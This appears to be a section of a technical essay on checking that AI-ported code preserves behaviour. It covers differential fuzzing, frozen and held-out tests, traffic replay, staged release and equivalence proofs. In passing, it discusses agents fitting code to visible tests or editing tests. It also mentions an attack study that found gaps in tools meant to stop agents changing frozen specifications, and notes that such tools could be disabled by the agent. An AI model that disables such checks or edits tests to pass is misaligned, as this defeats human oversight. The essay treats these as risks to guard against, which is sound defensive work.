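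Generated tests could still have helped, because they are good at things that people rarely do by hand. The four regressions that Sumner describes would have made different demands on a generator that took its expected results from the Zig version:

| Regression in Bun | What a generated test would have needed |
|---|---|
| Hot reloading failed | The optimised build, and the right sequence of edits to a React project |
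| Odd-length text crashed the program | A damaged UTF-16 file |
| The limit on file names fell | More than 270,272 file names |
| A stray letter appeared | The exact text on an interactive screen |

The damaged text would have been the easiest bug for generated tests to catch. A fuzzer that varied the length of UTF-16 files would soon have created one with an odd length, and the two versions would have produced different output. Generated tests could also have caught the stray letter if the tool recorded screen output. The file-name limit would have been much harder to catch, because most generators are biased toward small inputs that run quickly. A generated suite would have been a useful addition to Bun's own tests, but these cases don't suggest that it could have replaced them.

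Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its own projects in *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026), which describes a port of the service through which customers' programs reach Claude. It argues that large, well-tested codebases such as Bun suit an AI model because the tests provide a reliable way to check the work. Users of a live service, however, often depend on quirks that no test covers. Claude wrote a first version of the core code in about a week, but establishing that it matched the Python version was harder. Anthropic checked the new service against the existing one, and teams of agents traced and fixed the differences.

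## What other checks would make a pass stronger evidence?

A team can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results, a check that Bun's port lacked. It can also add rules that make the test suite harder to pass by accident. For small pieces of code, it can now try to prove that the two versions agree on every input.

### Rules for the suite

Taking expected results from the old version keeps a fault in the new version from becoming a test's expected result. This takes little effort as long as the old version still builds and runs. Results that come from undefined behaviour are unreliable, so Arvinte and Cornelius told their test-writing agent to avoid it and added instrumentation to catch it.

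A team can also freeze the tests before anyone writes the new code, so that nobody adjusts the tests to fit the code. Wakim's *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring* describes a version of this at the monitoring company Datadog. For each function, engineers gave the model the old code, the new data layout and a test that did not yet pass.

An instruction not to edit the tests is weak protection. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which software blocks an agent's attempts to change frozen specifications. Philipp's deliberate attacks on the system exposed six gaps in its enforcement tools, which have since been repaired. The tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. Keeping the tests on a machine where the agent has no write access would be safer.

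Freezing a test suite also preserves its mistakes. A frozen suite would have blocked Bun's port because of the test with 25,000 nested tables. Under Philipp's rules, an agent that finds a specification unworkable may report the conflict with evidence, but can't edit the specification to resolve it.

Held-out tests can catch code that an agent has fitted to the tests it can see. They leave the agent with less information for repairs, because a test is no longer held out once the agent learns why its code failed. They also reflect any gaps in their author's understanding, so it matters who writes them.

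*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) describes Aqueduct, a system that combines several of these rules. It ports programs to Lean, a language for both running code and proving things about it. Three agents port the same program in different ways. Once their versions are frozen, three other agents write tests, looking especially for inputs on which the versions produce different results. Ordinary software compares the results with those of the original program and picks the best port. Further agents then repair that port without seeing all the tests, and a repair counts only if it breaks nothing that already worked.

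On 40 programs, these ports passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% for ports by a single agent. On nine of the programs, the single agent's port passed none. Much of the rest of the gain came from rare combinations of options, malformed inputs and exact error messages. Separate authors and withheld tests improve a port, but they don't guarantee that it preserves behaviour, since about one hidden test in eight still failed.

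Requiring a minimum mutation score guards against tests that run code without detecting faults in it. The team can measure the score on the old version before the port begins. If a tool makes 2,000 mutants and the suite takes 30 seconds, testing them all takes about 17 hours on one processor core. Requiring 100% would be a mistake because some mutants behave exactly like the original code, so no test can catch them. The mutants that survive the tests are more useful than the score, since each one either points to a missing check or is harmless. Aqueduct's test-writing agents use survivors in this way. The suite can still miss faults that are unlike the mutants.

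### Watching more behaviour

Differential fuzzing can continue for days after the recorded tests pass. Ten cores doing 1,000 comparisons a second each complete about 2.6 billion in three days. Much of the human work used to be writing a generator that turns a fuzzer's random bytes into inputs the program accepts. Dristi and Dwyer have a language model write the generator. Their tool tries it on 100 random byte strings and returns any errors to the model to fix.

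The tool accepts a generator only if the original program handles the generated inputs normally. In the tool's evaluation, only 8 of about 459,000 inputs made the original program fail. This rule helps the fuzzer get past the first validity check and deep into the code, but the comparison rarely covers inputs that a program rejects. Testing a parcel of −1 kg or a damaged text file would need a second generator that deliberately produces bad inputs.

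Sanitizers are checks that a compiler adds to a program to detect errors such as reading past the end of a list. They can expose a fault even when the output is right. They slow the program, often to about half speed, and check only the code that the test inputs reach.

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can cover error handling that no test triggers. But it usually looks for particular kinds of fault, so a clean result is weak evidence that two versions behave the same. Intel's libgit2 port, for example, compiled under a setting that rejects all unsafe code but still crashed on `git blame`.

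#### Real traffic

Replaying recorded production traffic shows how the new version handles real user requests. *Tap compare testing for service migration* describes the method for a service rewritten from Python to Go. The Python service answers the user, the Go service receives a copy of the request, and a tool compares the two responses. The Go service writes to a separate copy of the database, so its mistakes cannot reach real data. The team starts with requests that only read data and fixes the Go version until the mismatches stop.

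If the requests are a random sample of use, a clean run supports the 3/*n* bound on the failure rate, which most generated suites cannot support. The comparison requires the team to store or copy customers' data safely and keep two databases in step. Google's engineers call a migration "client-transparent" if both systems match in everything users can observe, *for all existing traffic*. That definition doesn't cover requests that nobody currently sends or attacks that nobody has tried yet.

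Running both versions side by side makes the same comparison continuously. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes doing this for the part of the Ladybird web browser that turns JavaScript into bytecode, the instructions that the browser's engine runs. Under Kling's direction, coding agents ported that part from C++ to Rust in about two weeks, producing some 25,000 lines. Kling required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte, and it did on 65,359 tests. Kling then browsed the web with both versions running, comparing their output for every script on every page.

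Comparing bytecode is stricter than comparing a page's final behaviour, and it shows more precisely where two versions differ. It also requires the port to imitate the old design. Kling's Rust code even copies how the C++ version assigns storage for temporary values, and Kling admits that the code reads like translated C++.

#### Staged release

A staged release sends a small share of users to the new version first, and rollback returns them to the old one if something goes wrong. In Red Hat's *How we rewrote production UI without stopping it* (2026), a setting determines which version users see, and "Rollback is a flag flip." Red Hat's new version also added features, so its users were testing those as well as preserved behaviour.

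Suppose a service handles 10 million operations a day and sends 1% of them to a new version that gets 0.03% wrong. The fault affects about 30 operations on the first day, instead of the 3,000 it would affect if the new version handled them all. Somebody still has to notice those 30, and a customer charged 9 instead of 5 may not complain. Switching back to the old version doesn't correct invoices that have already gone out.

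Rollback also requires keeping the old version working. Ladybird (2026) reported in February that its Rust version was on by default, with one setting to restore the C++ version and another to run both and compare them. In March, Ladybird deleted the old C++ code, about 20,000 lines. That made maintenance easier, but Ladybird could no longer compare the two versions or roll back quickly.

### Proving that two versions agree

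A proof of equivalence covers inputs that nobody thought to test. The usual tool is a solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. Take the two parcel programs, with *w* for the weight:

old(*w*) = 5 if *w* ≤ 20, otherwise 9

new(*w*) = 5 if *w* < 20, otherwise 9

The checker asks the solver for a weight at which old(*w*) ≠ new(*w*). The prices differ only if one program gives the lower rate and the other does not:

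(*w* ≤ 20 and *w* ≥ 20) or (*w* > 20 and *w* < 20).

No number satisfies the second half, and only *w* = 20 satisfies the first. The solver therefore returns 20 as a counterexample, and running both programs on it confirms that they give different prices, 5 and 9. The proof attempt fails, but it produces the input that the original test suite lacked.

Suppose that the AI model had written "charge 9 if *w* > 20, otherwise 5". The two programs would differ only for a weight that is both at most 20 and above 20, or neither. The solver proves that no such weight exists, so the programs agree for every weight, in kilograms or in grams.

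#### What the proof takes for granted

The logic of that last proof is correct, but its model of the programming language is too simple because it treats weights as ordinary numbers. If the program stores weights in floating-point form, a weight can also be NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every comparison of NaN with 20 using "<=" or ">" is false, so the old program would charge 9 and the new one 5.

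A proof also needs a stated notion of equivalence. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, distinguish three:

- *Full equivalence* means that the versions finish on the same inputs and give the same outputs, old bugs included.
- *Partial equivalence* requires agreement only on inputs for which the old version finishes.
- *Conditional equivalence* requires agreement only where the old version already had some desired property, such as not misusing memory.

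Conditional equivalence suits a port made for security because it lets the new version differ where the old one was unsafe. But someone has to choose the property, and a careless choice could exempt behaviour that users rely on. Charalambous and colleagues' method also covers only inputs on which both versions finish, so it would not detect a port that runs forever where the original stopped.

The solver can also be wrong. Philipp found faults in four solvers, including the widely used z3, that made them report that no solution exists when one does. In an equivalence check, such a fault could produce a proof that two versions of the code are equivalent when they behave differently.

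#### One function at a time

Comparing two large programs in a single formula quickly becomes too much work. Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman's regression verification divides the task by matching functions in the old and new versions. *Program Equivalence for Assisted Grading of Functional Programs (Extended Version)* (2020) summarises the method as turning loops into recursive functions, then replacing matched calls with "uninterpreted functions", which are assumed only to give equal outputs for equal inputs.

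Suppose both parcel programs add up the prices in an order. Once the checker has proved that the two price functions agree, it can replace both with the same unknown function *p*. It then only has to show that each program adds *p*(*w*) once for every parcel. To cover orders of any length, it assumes that the loop totals for the remaining parcels agree and shows that adding one more parcel keeps them equal.

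The substitution can discard facts that the proof needs. If the new program uses the constant 5 for a 10 kg parcel instead of calling the price function, it is still correct. But the checker cannot complete the proof, because the substitution has removed the fact that *p*(10) is 5. Code that an AI model has thoroughly reorganised may also have few functions that can be matched to the old ones.

#### Checking each translation

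Translation validation checks each of a translator's outputs instead of proving the translator itself correct. Alive2, for example, compares code before and after an optimisation by LLVM, a set of tools many compilers are built on. It uses a solver to look for an input on which the optimised code does something the original could not.

Alive2 checks each loop only up to a fixed number of repetitions. A similar checker that stopped at eight parcels per order would accept a port whose parcel counter overflows at the 256th. Such a checker may also fail to reach an answer. Ye and colleagues report that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs from one AI system that rewrites loops for speed. Asking a language model to judge the remaining programs is risky, since another system they cite, which paired a bounded checker with an AI judge, had a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

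*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) removes the loop limit. Its tool, R2C2, compiles a C program and its Rust port to LLVM's intermediate language, so that both have the same form. An AI agent then writes a proof that the Rust version does nothing the C version couldn't also do. A proof assistant, Rocq, checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent.

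R2C2 proved 486 of 519 AI-written ports correct. It proposed a counterexample for 26 others and could not handle the last seven. Only three of the counterexamples were real. In one, the C program stores the length of a text in a 32-bit number. For a text of 2<sup>32</sup> + 3 characters, the number wraps round to 3, so the C program reads only three characters, while the Rust program reads on and crashes. Hardly any test suite would contain a text of more than four billion characters.

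The other 23 counterexamples involved inputs whose results the C standard leaves undefined, so a person had to review each one. Even the proofs depend on Kim and colleagues' models of 25 C and 49 Rust library functions, on the compilers being correct, and on limits the researchers set by hand, such as requiring a list to be non-empty.

### How large a program can a proof cover?

Proofs exist for much larger programs, but they establish properties other than equivalence. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel written for teaching. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to verify the memory safety of parts of a widely used compression library.

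| Work | What the proofs establish | Code covered | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, short programs | The Rust port does only what the C version could do | 486 ports; programs average 13 lines, the longest has 154 | 23 minutes and $2.91 on average |
| Kim and colleagues, image library | The same, for its functions that read and write files | 312 lines of C | 19.6 hours |
| Ye and colleagues | A faster function equals the one it replaces | 92 functions in 17 programs | Not reported |
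| Shlyakhtun and colleagues | Decoder functions use memory safely and meet a specification | 22 functions | 1,595 agent sessions |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The system's console output follows stated rules | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 102 days |

For ports, the largest of these equivalence results covers a library of a few hundred lines, and Bun had about 1,700 times as many. The xv6 proof shows that agents can verify larger programs, but it took 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs. The theorem only restricts what the system may print, so a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it.

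Ye and colleagues' 92 proofs have a different gap. Each proof connects a fast Lean function to a slower one from an Aqueduct port, but only tests connect that port to the original C, C++, Go or Rust program. The proofs also don't cover input and output, such as reading files or using a network.

Agents still struggle to organise proofs across many files. In *Vero* (2026), the best agent completed 27 of 43 tasks that each require both code and proofs for a whole project. Some small programs are already good candidates for proof. *Heimdall* (2026) ports eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel, to Rust, and counts a port as successful only if it is formally equivalent to the original.

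### An illustrative gate for a small parsing library

The following merge gate is an example with invented numbers. An AI agent is to port a team's 2,000-line C library for reading settings files to Rust without changing its behaviour.

The team first lists what it will compare: returned values, error codes, the line number in each error, and running time within a factor of two. The port may differ only where the C version reads past the end of a file's contents, and there it must return an error.

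| Step | If it fails | What a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record 20,000 tests from the old version under sanitizers, reach a mutation score of 90%, freeze the tests | Add tests before the port begins | The suite notices most small faults in the old code |
| 2. Compile the port without unsafe code and run static analysis | The agent repairs the port | The port's own code avoids the memory errors that safe Rust excludes |
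| 3. Run all the frozen tests on the optimised build | The agent repairs the port | The versions agree on those 20,000 inputs |
| 4. Fuzz both versions for three days, with valid and damaged files | The agent repairs the port, and the input joins the suite | Differences that this fuzzer reaches easily are unlikely |
| 5. Attempt proofs for small functions, such as the one that reads numbers | Repair real differences; rely on tests where the proof is unfinished | Those functions agree on every input, within the proof's assumptions |
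| 6. Stop all edits and compare the versions on 30,000 real files, chosen at random and never used before | Repair, return to step 2 and draw new files | With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 such files give a different result |
| 7. Merge behind a switch, release to 1% of users, and keep comparing | Switch back to the old version | The versions also agree on current use so far |

A separate agent writes the tests in step 1, and a person approves any later change to an expected result. Suppose the fuzzer finds that the C version silently cuts off numbers longer than 400 digits, while the port reads them in full. The person can either require the port to copy the old behaviour or permit a second difference. The porting agent cannot make that choice by editing the test.

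The order matters because the agent uses the failures in steps 2 to 5 to improve the port, so only step 6 can provide a failure rate. A port that keeps failing step 6 needs a person's attention, because each new attempt makes it more likely that a faulty version passes by luck.

Step 7 can catch problems that the 30,000 files could not, such as a program that calls the library in an unusual way. So the team should decide before the merge how long to keep the old version, perhaps until the comparison has covered a full year-end.
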